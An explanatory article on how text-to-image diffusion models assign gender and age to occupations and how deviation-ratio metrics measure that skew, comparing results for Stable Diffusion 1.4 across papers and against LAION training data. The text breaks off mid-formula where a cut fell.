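# Gender and age stereotypes in AI-generated images of occupations, and how deviation-ratio metrics measure them

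## How an image generator gives an occupation a gender and an age

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as the widely used Stable Diffusion or FLUX, turns random noise into a picture step by step, following a written description called a prompt. Researchers call a prompt like "a photo of a nurse" neutral because it names an occupation but gives no gender or age. A realistic picture of a nurse cannot leave these out in the same way, because it shows a face, hair and a build, from which viewers infer a gender and a rough age.

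For *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) gave six models that anyone can download the prompt "a portrait of a nurse", with extra words asking for a realistic photograph. They made 100 images per model, then did the same with each of four adjectives in front of "portrait". All 3,000 nurses were women. In the United States, 87% of registered nurses are women, according to the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown (2026) use in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about 390 men.

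### From noise to a picture

The explanation begins with training. Stable Diffusion rests on a design from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. One network, the encoder, compresses each training picture into a small grid of numbers, the latent, and a partner network, the decoder, expands such a grid back into a picture. The training program takes the latent of a captioned picture, mixes in a random amount of noise, and passes the result to a third network together with the caption. That network has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its weights to make this average error as small as possible:

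L = average of ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) ‖²

Here ε is the noise that the program added, z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, y is the caption, τ is the text encoder that converts the caption into numbers, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. Under a squared error, the best prediction is an average over the training pictures that could have produced the noisy latent, weighted by how probable each one is given the caption. If most pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, the prediction for a very noisy latent leans towards a woman.

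To make a new picture, the program starts from a grid of pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, 20 times in most of the models that Vandewiele and colleagues ran. The decoder then expands the finished latent into the picture. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise, so repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same picture, and changing only the seed gives a different one. All the variety among one model's pictures of nurses therefore comes from the seeds, and a heavy skew means that almost every seed leads to the same kind of person.

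### What the text encoder does

The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Early Stable Diffusion versions use the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches a picture, while some newer generators use a large language model. The vectors enter the denoising network through a mechanism called cross-attention. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes this mechanism in terms of queries, keys and values. Each region of the partly formed picture produces a query, and each word vector produces a key and a value. The closer a region's query is to a word's key, the more of that word's value is added to the region.

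The value for "nurse" carries the visual features that went with the word in training, including a uniform, a stethoscope and features that viewers take as signs of gender and age. Gandikota and colleagues call these additions "implicit assumptions" and note that a prompt for a pack of roses usually yields red ones, though it names no colour, just as a prompt for a doctor usually yields a man. The procedure does not mark gender as a detail that the user left open, so gender comes in with the other features.

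### What guidance adds

Pictures made in this way tend to match their prompts only loosely. Most generators therefore apply a correction from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program blanks out the caption at random, so that the same network also learns to predict noise without any prompt. At each step of generation it makes both predictions and combines them:

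guided prediction = prediction without prompt + λ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

When the guidance scale λ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever distinguishes a picture of a nurse from a picture in general, which makes the images match the prompt more closely but reduces their diversity. Users can set λ; Vandewiele and colleagues used 4 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 8 for Stable Diffusion XL.

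A simplified calculation shows how guidance can increase a gender imbalance. In theory, guidance favours the pictures that a classifier would most confidently label "nurse". Suppose that how nurse-like a picture is depends only on the gender of the person in it. Let p(a | nurse) be the share of gender a among pictures of nurses at λ = 1, and p(a) its share among pictures made without a prompt. The guided share is then proportional to p(a | nurse)^λ ÷ p(a)^(λ−1). If 80% of the nurses are women at λ = 1, and unprompted pictures are evenly split, the share of women rises to 94% at λ = 2 and 98% at λ = 3.

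Real models shift less than this, and not always in the expected direction. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, each in four wordings. In occupations where men are the majority of the US workforce, stronger guidance raised the share of men in 75% of cases on Stable Diffusion 3 and 96% on FLUX.2. Where it rose, the average increase was 8 and 18 percentage points respectively. In occupations with a female majority, stronger guidance raised the share of women in 71% and 40% of cases. Kim and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the prediction without a prompt, which leans towards women in both models. The formula subtracts that prediction, so guidance moves the picture towards men. In the simplified calculation, too, guidance increases a group's share only if that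 share is higher with the prompt than without it. The measured turning points, above which guidance increased the share of women, were 61% and 63% women. They fell to 52% and 50% when the researchers shifted the blank prompt towards men.

### When gender and age settle

An image generator sets a picture's broad layout before its details. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process in four models by running the same seed twice in each, once with "man" in the prompt and once with "woman". The two layouts reached about 80% of their final difference within the first 10 to 20% of the generation steps, and the gender became recognisable at about the same time. When the prompt named one gender for the early steps and then switched to the other, the second gender appeared in only 50 to 81% of the images in three of the four models.

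These prompts named a gender, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model responds to "a photo of a nurse". A closer test used a neutral prompt for the early steps and a gendered prompt for the rest. The requested gender appeared 9 to 11 percentage points less often than when the gendered prompt was used throughout. In some images, then, the neutral prompt had already led the model towards the other gender, and the later prompt did not reverse this. No prompt in the experiment mentioned age, but the women looked younger than the men, on average, in 79 of 80 combinations of occupation and model.

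### Why one picture shows nothing

Bias here is a property of the distribution that a model's pictures come from, so only a set of pictures can show it. A single picture of a female nurse could come from a model that draws only women, one that matches the American workforce, or one that draws women half of the time. The last of these would draw ten women in a row with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

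Because of sampling noise, even a model that draws women and men equally often will rarely produce exactly half of each in a finite set of images. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 images, 9.8 points with 100 and 6 points with 250. Even if 100 out of 100 images of nurses show women, the model could still draw men up to about 3% of the time.

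The margin matters when an audit generates only a few images per occupation. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) tests the generator Midjourney on 67 occupations, with one image for each of two neutral wordings. Men appear in 73.9% of the 134 images, which is good evidence of a skew across the whole list, but two images are too few to establish a skew for any one occupation. The overall percentage would also change with a different list of occupations.

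### The measurement procedure

The usual way of measuring these stereotypes predates image generators. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, collected the top 100 Google image results for each of many occupations in July 2013. Paid online workers labelled the people as women or men, and the researchers compared the shares with US labour statistics for the 45 occupations that gave usable results. Using a statistical model, they estimated that an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in its search results. They also found some evidence that the results exaggerated each job's majority gender. When they tested whether such pictures affect beliefs, a result page with ten percentage points more women raised viewers' estimates of the share of women in the job by only about 0.7 points. Later studies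 kept most of this design, although generators make new images instead of ranking existing photographs.

An audit of a generator starts with a list of occupations. Gupta and Brown picked 20, half of them historically male and half historically female. Many other studies use the WinoBias professions, about 35 occupations from a language benchmark on gender bias. The audit then needs prompt templates, which are phrases with a gap for the occupation. "A photo of a {occupation}" is the standard one, and Gupta and Brown add four more, including "a headshot of a {occupation}". The template has to be neutral, and it should produce one person. Vandewiele and colleagues chose "a portrait of" because the bare prompt "a surgeon" often produced a group. Wording alone can also change the result. In the Midjourney test, 82.1% of the images showed men when the prompt named the occupation, compared with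 65.7% when it described the role instead. Using several templates helps separate the effect of one phrase from the model's general behavior.

The researchers then generate N images for each occupation. Gupta and Brown use 100 per model, from five templates and 20 seeds, with the same seeds for every model and occupation. An attribute classifier then assigns each image to a group. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, a survey by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), describes several kinds of classifier in use. Some programs judge the face alone. CLIP compares the whole image with phrases such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and picks the closer match. Other studies ask a visual question-answering model about the person's gender or rely on human labellers. All of these methods make mistakes, and the score changes if they mislabel one group more often than another.

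The rest is arithmetic. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, write the share of a group as the number of images that the classifier assigns to it, divided by N. They define bias as the deviation of the shares from a reference, here called the target distribution:

bias for group a = share of a in the images − share of a in the target

The people in these images do not exist, so they have only a perceived gender and a perceived age, which a viewer or a classifier infers from the image. Most studies in the survey by Wu and colleagues allow two genders, though a few add a non-binary or neutral category. *Fair Diffusion* (2023), an early study of how to correct the skew, treats the restriction to two genders as a limit of the available classifiers, not as a view about gender. A classifier with two labels must assign one of them to an androgynous figure. For age, classifiers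 return either an estimate in years or an age band.

### Three targets

How far a set of images deviates depends on the target it is compared with. A parity target gives every group an equal share, which means half women and half men in every occupation or, with three age bands, a third each. *Fair Diffusion* uses parity as its gender target for more than 150 occupations, with 250 images of each. A workforce target uses each group's share of the people who do the job, usually taken from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. If every nurse in a set of images is a woman, the share of women is 50 percentage points above parity and 13 points above the share in the American workforce.

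The training-data target is each group's share of the images the model learned from, so deviation from it measures what the model adds. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compares training and generated images for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Women make up 95.2% of the dietitians in the training images and between 99.8% and 100% of those in the generated images, depending on the prompt. The generated shares are about 50 points from parity but less than 5 from the training data. For dentists, women make up 58.6% of the training images and between 5.4% and 41.9% of the generated ones, so the generated shares fall further below the training share than below parity.

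People disagree about which target a product should follow, and the dispute became public when Google's Gemini drew criticism for its images of people in February 2024. Researchers who use parity as the target usually summarize each group's share of the images in one number, the deviation ratio, which runs from 0 when the groups are perfectly balanced to 1 when every image shows the same group.

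## Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the WinoBias professions: the deviation ratio defined

The papers that developed the deviation ratio mostly tested one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, on one list of prompts, the WinoBias professions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in August 2022 and is old for an image generator, but Gupta and Brown found that later versions still show a larger share of men than the US workforce has. Researchers still often use version 1.4 so that they can compare new correction methods with published scores. *RespoDiff* (2025), for example, reports the deviation ratio of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 36 professions.

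### The WinoBias professions

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published WinoBias in 2018 as a test for language software. Each sentence mentions two people by their occupations and uses a pronoun such as "he" or "she", and the software must identify who the pronoun refers to. A program that relies on stereotypes will link "she" to a secretary even when the pronoun refers to the other person. The test requires occupations with a strong gender association, which Zhao and colleagues found using US labour force statistics.

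Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adapted the list for images. They dropped "editor" and "accountant" because Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not generate people for these words, and "mover" because the classifier CLIP could not sort the images into women and men. They also changed some of the stereotypes. For instance, WinoBias lists tailor as a female occupation, but most of the tailors the model generated were men.

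This left 35 professions, and Gandikota and colleagues also report 35. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses 36, adding "doctor" to the list from Orgad and colleagues, which already includes "physician". *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses 37, while *FairImagen* (2025) describes WinoBias as a set of 46 professions and extends it to 120. A difference of one profession hardly changes an average, but two papers that both cite "WinoBias" may not have used the same prompts.

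The 36 WinoBias professions are jobs that people already associate with one gender, so an average over them shows how strongly a model skews in such jobs, not in occupations in general. The list does not include "surgeon", a frequent example in discussions of image generators.

### Four formulas

An early relative of the deviation ratio appears in a paper by Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), *DALL-Eval*, which tests image generators for both reasoning skills and social bias. It measures how far the shares of the groups lie from equal shares, on average. If there are C groups and p_c is the share of group c, the mean absolute deviation is

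MAD = (1/C) × sum over all groups of |p_c − 1/C|

With two genders, the shares of women and men are always equally far from one half, so the MAD, which averages the two distances, equals either one. If 90% of the images show men, the MAD is 0.4. If every image shows a man, it reaches its maximum of 0.5.

That maximum depends on the number of groups, C. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), which uses the same measure, gives it as (2/C) × (1 − 1/C), which is 0.5 for two genders and 0.278 for six racial categories. A MAD of 0.25 is therefore a moderate skew for gender but a nearly complete one for race.

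For the gender test, *DALL-Eval* uses prompts of the form "a person who works as a nurse" and generates nine images for each. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, then classifies the person's appearance as male or female. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a gender MAD of 0.3618. Dividing this by the maximum of 0.5 gives 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Orgad and colleagues build the scale from 0 to 1 into the formula. They write F for the percentage of images of a profession that show women, and define

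Δ = |F − 50| / 50

They calculate Δ for each profession and average the results over the list. Their main subject is a method for editing a model's unstated assumptions, and they use Δ to compare the model before and after the edit. The average was 0.57 before the edit.

Gandikota and colleagues, whose team includes Orgad and Belinkov, replace the fixed 50 with a desired share:

Δ = |p_desired − p_actual| / p_desired

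p_desired is the share a group should have in the images, and p_actual is the share it has. For gender, p_desired is set to one half.

Li and colleagues needed a formula that would also work for race, for which they used three groups. If N is the number of images and N_c the number that the classifier assigns to group c, their version is

Δ = max over c of |N_c/N − 1/C| / (1 − 1/C)

The numerator is the distance of a group's share from parity. The denominator is the greatest possible distance, which occurs when every image shows the same group. "Max over c" means calculating this fraction for every group and keeping the largest. This is the general form of the deviation ratio, and the only one of the four that works for any number of groups and always ranges from 0 to 1.

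### Where the formulas agree

The formulas of Orgad et al., Gandikota et al. and Li et al. all give the same number when there are two genders and the target is equal shares. If p is the share of women, the share of men is 1 − p.

- Orgad and colleagues: F is 100p, so |100p − 50| / 50 = |2p − 1|.
- Gandikota and colleagues: the desired share is 1/2, so |1/2 − p| / (1/2) = |2p − 1|.
- Li and colleagues: C is 2, so the fraction for women is |p − 1/2| / (1/2) = |2p − 1|. The fraction for men is the same, because their share is equally far from one half, and so is the maximum.

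The expression |2p − 1| also equals the absolute difference between the shares of women and men. A gender score of 0.30 means the two shares are 30 percentage points apart, as with 65% and 35%. Adding 1 to the score and dividing by 2 gives the majority's share.

The formulas give different results when the target is not an even split between two groups. Suppose the target is the share of women among American nurses, 87%, and every nurse in the images is a woman. Under the formula of Gandikota and colleagues, the score is 0.13 / 0.87 = 0.15 if one counts women, but 0.13 / 0.13 = 1 if one counts men. Any group with no images scores 1, so the same images can be rated close to the target or far from it, depending on which group is counted. The formula of Li and colleagues avoids this ambiguity only by fixing the target at parity, so it cannot measure deviation from a workforce target.

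If one of three groups with equal desired shares fills all the images, its distance from the desired share of 1/3 is 2/3. Gandikota and colleagues divide this distance by the desired share, which gives a score of 2, while Li and colleagues divide it by 2/3, which gives 1.

Li and colleagues use the largest distance from parity, while *DALL-Eval* uses the average. This choice makes a difference only with four or more groups. The distances above parity always add up to the same total as those below it, so with two or three groups the largest distance equals the others combined, and the two measures agree once each is on a scale from 0 to 1. With four groups, if two share the images equally and the other two are absent, the deviation ratio is 0.33, while the rescaled MAD is 0.67.

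### The scores of Stable Diffusion 1.4

Li and colleagues put each of their 36 professions into five templates: "an image of", "a picture of", "a photo of", "a headshot of" and "a portrait of". They report generating 150 images per profession, or 5,400 in all, with a guidance scale of 7.5. They used CLIP to classify the images by gender.

The average gender score of the unmodified model was 0.68. At that score, 84% of an occupation's images show the same gender. Few professions were close to this average. Fourteen of the 36 scored 0.90 or more, and six of these (construction worker, farmer, laborer, mechanic, nurse and sheriff) scored 1.00. Another six scored below 0.20, including assistant at 0.02 and counselor at 0.00. CEO scored 0.92 and teacher 0.30.

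A deviation ratio of 0.92 means that the majority gender appears in (1 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.96 of the images. Of 150 images, 144 show one gender and 6 show the other, which gives |144/150 − 1/2| / (1/2) = 0.46 / 0.5 = 0.92.

The published gender scores for the unmodified model may be based on only 100 of the 150 images per profession. All of them are even hundredths, such as 0.30, 0.68 and 0.92, which is what 100 images would produce, because moving one image from one gender to the other would change the score by 0.02. With 150 images, a score of exactly 0.30 would require 97.5 images of one gender. If only 100 images were used, 0.92 means that 96 of them show the same gender, which is the same proportion as 144 of 150.

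The table gives the scores for ten professions, with and without the word "successful" in the prompt. Its last column shows the percentage of women that Orgad and colleagues found for the same professions and model, but with different prompts.

| Profession | Δ, plain prompt | Δ, with "successful" | Women, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.0% |
| Laborer | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.6% |
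| Construction worker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| Nurse | 1.00 | 0.98 | 100.0% |
| Secretary | 0.64 | 0.92 | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 0.70 | 0.54 | 16.8% |
| Physician | 0.78 | 0.30 | 12.0% |
| Lawyer | 0.68 | 0.36 | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.48 | 84.8% |
| Designer | 0.12 | 0.72 | 52.0% |
| Average of the full list | 0.68 | 0.70 | 43.1% |

### Adding the word "successful"

The prompts with "successful" are based on an observation by Gandikota and colleagues, who generated 100 images each for "person" and "successful person". Men appeared in 50% of the images for "person" and 88% of those for "successful person", so adding "successful", which does not mention gender, raised the deviation ratio from 0 to 0.76.

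Li and colleagues built a second, harder set of prompts by adding "successful" to every template, as in "a photo of a successful doctor". They expected the word to produce more images of men. The average deviation ratio rose only from 0.68 to 0.70 because large changes in individual professions mostly cancelled out. Scores rose for 15 professions, fell for 20 and stayed the same for one, and the average change, ignoring sign, was 0.21. The ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.92 for secretary and from 0.12 to 0.72 for designer, but fell from 0.70 to 0.54 for analyst and from 0.72 to 0.02 for cook.

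Some of these changes are the opposite of what one might expect. Only 12% of the physicians in Orgad and colleagues' images were women, so the score of 0.78 for the plain prompt almost certainly means that about 89% of the images showed men. With "successful", the score is 0.30, which allows at most 65% men. Adding the word must have increased the share of women among the physicians, the opposite of its effect on "person". The same reasoning applies to lawyers and drivers. Gandikota and colleagues point out that the words in a prompt combine in ways that are hard to predict, and these scores support that point more than a general rule that "successful" means "male".

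For the secretary, the scores don't show whether the stereotype became stronger or the word reversed it. The first score, 0.64, probably means that 82% of the images showed women, given how often the model draws secretaries as women. The later score, 0.92, could mean either 96% women or 96% men.

### One model, several baselines

The papers disagree about how skewed Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, even though they share a metric and all use CLIP as the classifier.

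| Paper | Professions | Images of each | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | 35 | 120 | 0.57 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 37 | 250 | 0.62 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 35 | 250 | 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues | 36 | 150 | 0.68 |

Three of the papers report an uncertainty of only 0.01 to 0.02 for their average, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole spread. The differences are much larger for single professions. For the teacher, Orgad and colleagues report 0.72, Gandikota and colleagues 0.42, and Li and colleagues 0.30. For the janitor, Orgad and colleagues report 0.18 and Li and colleagues 0.96.

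The wording of the prompts probably accounts for much of this. Li and colleagues ask for a plain picture or portrait of one person. Orgad and colleagues use test prompts that specify a setting or a medium, such as "a baker in the workplace" or "a painting of a baker", and generate 24 images for each. In their data, women made up 76% of the bakers in the workplace but 36% of the painted ones. A score therefore depends on both the model and the prompts, so the fair comparison for a corrected model is the unmodified model under the same prompts.

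*RespoDiff* gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 a gender score of 0.70 on the "successful" prompts, the same as Li and colleagues. Its race score and its measure of how well the images fit the prompts also match theirs to the last digit. Separate sets of random images are unlikely to produce three identical results, so the 0.70 is probably reused and adds no independent evidence.

### What the absolute value discards

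The vertical bars in all these formulas make negative differences positive, which removes the direction of the skew. A model that draws only male surgeons and only female nurses has a deviation ratio of 1 for each profession, and so an average of 1. A model that draws only men in both jobs gets the same scores, although it leaves women out altogether rather than reproducing a stereotype about who does which job. A model that draws only female surgeons and only male nurses would also score 1.

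The real scores have the same ambiguity. Li and colleagues report a score of 1.00 for both nurse and construction worker, but the percentages from Orgad and colleagues show that the nurses are all women and the construction workers nearly all men.

Women were in the minority in 22 of the 35 professions and in the majority in 13, and their share averaged 43% across the professions. On these prompts, the main fault of Stable Diffusion 1.4 was therefore that it assigned women and men to different jobs, and a general shortage of women was the smaller part of the problem. The average score of 0.57 does not distinguish between these faults, because a model that drew 78.5% men in every profession would have the same average.

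*DALL-Eval* also reports a signed average, which shows the direction of the skew. It counts each man as −1 and each woman as +1, so an average of −1 means only men and +1 means only women. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and another diffusion model, Karlo, have nearly equal MADs of 0.3618 and 0.3545, but their signed averages are −0.42 and −0.22, which correspond to 71% and 61% men. The two models were about equally far from parity within a typical profession, but Stable Diffusion leaned towards men more consistently across professions.

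A signed average is not enough by itself either. The model with male surgeons and female nurses has a signed average of 0, and so does a model that draws women and men equally often in both jobs. An audit needs the absolute score to tell these two models apart and the signed average to tell the stereotyped model from the all-male one.

The missing sign can also make a reversal look like a partial success. When Orgad and colleagues edited the model to balance its professions, the share of women among teachers fell from 84.8% to 35.2%. The deviation ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.32, which correctly shows that the teachers were closer to parity but does not show that the majority had changed from women to men.

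Opposite skews can also cancel out within a profession when images from different prompts are combined before taking the absolute value. In the images of Orgad and colleagues, designers were 52% women over all five prompts, but 76% for "a painting of a designer" and 16% for "a designer laughing". Those two prompts have deviation ratios of 0.52 and 0.68 when scored separately, while the combined images from all five prompts have a ratio of 0.04.

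Orgad and colleagues avoid part of this problem by publishing the percentage of women for every profession next to its score. Readers can calculate the deviation ratio from that percentage but not the reverse, because every ratio above 0 corresponds to two percentages, one above 50% and one below.

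## Stable Diffusion and its training images: where the skew comes from

A high deviation ratio may come entirely from skew in the training images, or the model may add to that skew. Researchers can check this for early versions of Stable Diffusion by comparing generated images with training images, because those versions learned from LAION-5B, a collection of web images and captions that was public at the time. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, by Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar, makes this comparison. The paradox is that a model is trained to fit its data, so there is no obvious reason why it should generate a smaller share of female engineers than the data contain.

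### The first comparison

Seshadri and colleagues studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They put each occupation into four prompts: "a photo of the face of", "a portrait photo of", and two that end in "smiling" or "at work". They generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt, or 124,000 per version. For comparison with the training data, they randomly selected 500 LAION images per occupation whose captions contained its name. From both sets, they kept only images that showed a single face and for which CLIP predicted a gender with a probability of at least 0.9. In a check on 200 images, CLIP agreed with the majority of seven human labellers 98% of the time.

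They define amplification for an occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the generated images are further from parity. Dividing A by 50 gives the difference between two deviation ratios. Women make up 88.8% of the nurses in the training images and 100% of the generated ones, so A is 50 − 38.8 = 11.2 percentage points, and the deviation ratio rises from 0.78 to 1.00.

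Like the deviation ratio, this formula does not show which gender is the majority. Women are 58.6% of the dentists in the training images and 41.4% of those that version 1.4 generates for the "face" prompt. Both shares are 8.6 points from parity, so A is 0 even though the majority changes from women to men. Seshadri and colleagues therefore leave out occupations whose majority changes.

Among the rest, amplification averaged 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5, about a quarter of the deviation ratio's full range. Women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training images and at most 2.6% of those that version 1.4 generated. These figures measure amplification against the training data, whereas Gupta and Brown measure it against the US workforce.

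### Captions that state a gender

The search matched any caption that named the occupation, including captions such as "portrait of smiling young female mechanic". The test prompts never mention gender, but 59.5% of the captions in the sample did, through a word like "woman", a pronoun or a first name.

This matters because captions tend to state gender when it is unexpected. A gender word, pronoun or name appeared in the captions of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. By these figures, dropping those captions lowers the share of women among mechanics from 17.6% to about 9%. Women made up 1.6% of the model's images for "a photo of the face of a mechanic", so its amplification for this prompt falls from 16 percentage points to about 7.

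The smaller set is more relevant because of how the model is trained. If most pictures of female mechanics have captions that include the word "female", the network can link the women to that word and link "mechanic" alone mostly to men. A neutral prompt then produces images that follow the pattern in pictures whose captions state no gender.

Over all occupations, dropping the captions with gender information reduced the average amplification of version 1.4 from 12.57 to 8.66 points.

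### Captions that resemble the prompts

Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. The random sample for "president" included the head of a local business association and a basketball team's president of basketball operations, while the model generated images of heads of state, often American ones. The sample for "teacher" included a percussion teacher and a classical guitar teacher. Captions can also imply gender without stating it, by mentioning clothes, activities or settings.

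To find closer matches, Seshadri and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a language model that represents sentences as vectors, which point in similar directions when the sentences have similar meanings. For each occupation, they selected the 500 captions nearest to the prompt, such as "Picture of a teacher in the classroom". This raised the average cosine similarity between captions and prompts, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, from 0.385 to 0.704. This correction alone reduced the amplification from 12.57 to 6.76 points. Combining it with the removal of gender information reduced the amplification to 4.35 points, about a third of the original figure.

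| Training images used for comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender information | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions nearest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Nearest captions without gender information | 4.35 | 3.59 |

In a further test, they changed the prompts instead of the reference, giving version 1.4 the original random captions and generating ten images for each. The average amplification was only 0.68 points. A low figure is largely expected, since most of the captions stated a gender and the generated images matched it 98.41% of the time. Captions that stated no gender are a better test, and for these the amplification was 2.05 points. Both values are small but statistically significantly different from zero.

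The two corrections change only what the generated images are compared with, so someone who asks for an engineer still gets a smaller share of women than appears in LAION images captioned with that word. The results show that most of the apparent amplification came from a pattern in the captions. They also suggest that adding pictures of female mechanics to the training data may do little to reduce the skew if the new captions say "female mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting captions to resemble the prompts that people use, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

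### An audit of the data, CLIP and the output

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) looked for gender bias in LAION-5B, CLIP and the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They reported their findings in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, the journal version of *Fair Diffusion*.

Researchers used CLIP to search LAION by image content instead of by caption. For each of more than 150 occupations, they measured how closely the images matched a phrase such as "a photo of the face of a firefighter". They kept the 1.83 million images that scored above a fixed threshold and sorted them by gender with the classifier FairFace. Women were the majority in 64 occupations and men in 86. Women's share was lower in science and engineering and higher in the arts and caregiving. Only about 5% of the occupations, including teacher, were close to balanced. The stereotypes are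 therefore already present in the training data.

An association test on CLIP measured whether it places pictures of men closer than pictures of women to, for example, engineering and further from caregiving. The effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average associations divided by the standard deviation, was 0.57 for engineering versus caregiving and 0.63 for science versus the arts. Both effects were in the stereotyped direction and unlikely to be due to chance. This is indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion, because the test compares pictures and Stable Diffusion uses only the part of CLIP that encodes text.

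Friedrich and colleagues generated images with the same phrase they had used to search LAION. The gender skew was stronger in the generated images than in the LAION images for 56% of the occupations, within 4 percentage points of it for 22%, and weaker for 22%. With 250 images per occupation, sampling noise can exceed 4 points, so some occupations may be in the wrong group by chance. The medians also moved further from parity, both for occupations with a female majority in LAION and for those with a male majority.

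These results are compatible with those of Seshadri and colleagues, who still found 4.01 points of amplification for the same prompt and model version after nearest-neighbour matching. Selecting images by their similarity to the prompt is a comparable correction, and it also leaves some amplification, which varies widely between occupations. But if CLIP rates pictures of male firefighters as better matches for "firefighter" than pictures of female ones, the LAION subset will contain too many men, and the audit will underestimate the skew the model adds.

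The audit found the same stereotypes in all three places but did not measure how much of the final skew each one causes. Friedrich and colleagues say this is hard to measure because the training data, the training objective and CLIP's biases interact.

### Text encoder or image generation?

In *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) tried to separate the text encoder's contribution to bias from that of the later stages in Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They first measured how much closer CLIP places an occupation's name to male words such as "he" and "father" than to female words such as "she" and "mother". They then made the same comparison using generated images of the occupation and of men and women. They call the difference in size between the two associations diffusion bias.

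Diffusion bias averaged 0.01 in both models for male-dominated occupations, sports and activities, and 0.05 for female-dominated ones. On Stable Diffusion 2, it was 0.01 for engineer and 0.06 for nurse. Mandal and colleagues conclude that image generation adds bias of its own, mainly in female-dominated categories.

The evidence is limited. The study used only 20 images per topic, and diffusion bias is an absolute value, so it does not show whether the images are more or less gendered than the text. A second measure, the ratio of the associations that involve images to those between words, was at least 1 for every topic, which suggests an increase. But this ratio becomes very large whenever the association between words is close to zero, as it did for gymnastics, where it reached 26. The summary for Stable Diffusion 2 also contains an error, since the reported average for male-dominated topics,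 3.15, exceeds the highest individual value, 2.87. The study gives some reason to think that the text encoder is not the only source of the skew, but its data are not enough to determine how much each stage contributes.

### Changing the data or the network

Experiments with small models can test causes more directly, because researchers control what goes into them. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models of different depths on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 58.32% of the people are women. Each model generated 10,000 images without a prompt.

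| Encoding blocks in the network | Women in the generated images |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% |
| 3 | 60.82% |
| 4 | 62.78% |
| 5 | 69.64% |
| 6 | 71.15% |

The shallowest network nearly reproduced the training share, while the deepest exceeded it by almost 13 points. A two-block network with about as many parameters as the six-block one generated 59.15% women, so the difference was due to depth rather than parameter count. Hakemi and colleagues also trained models on handwritten sixes and nines in proportions from 60:40 to 90:10, and the deeper networks again produced too many of the majority digit. They attribute this to the more abstract features in deeper networks, which blend neighbouring training examples into something that resembles the majority.

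These models had no captions, text encoder or guidance, so a mismatch between captions and prompts cannot explain the result. A model can therefore amplify a skew by itself. But Stable Diffusion is much larger and follows prompts, so the size of the effect may be quite different there.

### Changing the settings

The settings used to generate images can also change the skew after training. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained a model on faces in which at least 95% of the young people were women and at least 95% of the old people were men. They kept the model fixed and varied how it generated images. The link between age and gender was weaker in the images than in the training data when guidance was weak and steps were few, and stronger when guidance was strong.

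Roos and colleagues also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of generation steps between 6 and 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the steps increased, which raises the deviation ratio from 0.90 to 0.97. Image quality stopped improving early on, but the skew kept growing. The researchers suspect that taking fewer, larger steps causes errors early in generation, which push some images towards less common results. If so, runs with many steps come closest to what the model has learned. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few percentage points between a model and its training data may depend on the settings the researchers used.

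How much of the skew could guidance account for? Kim and colleagues split a model's bias at guidance scale λ into two parts:

total bias = (share at λ − share at the reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target)

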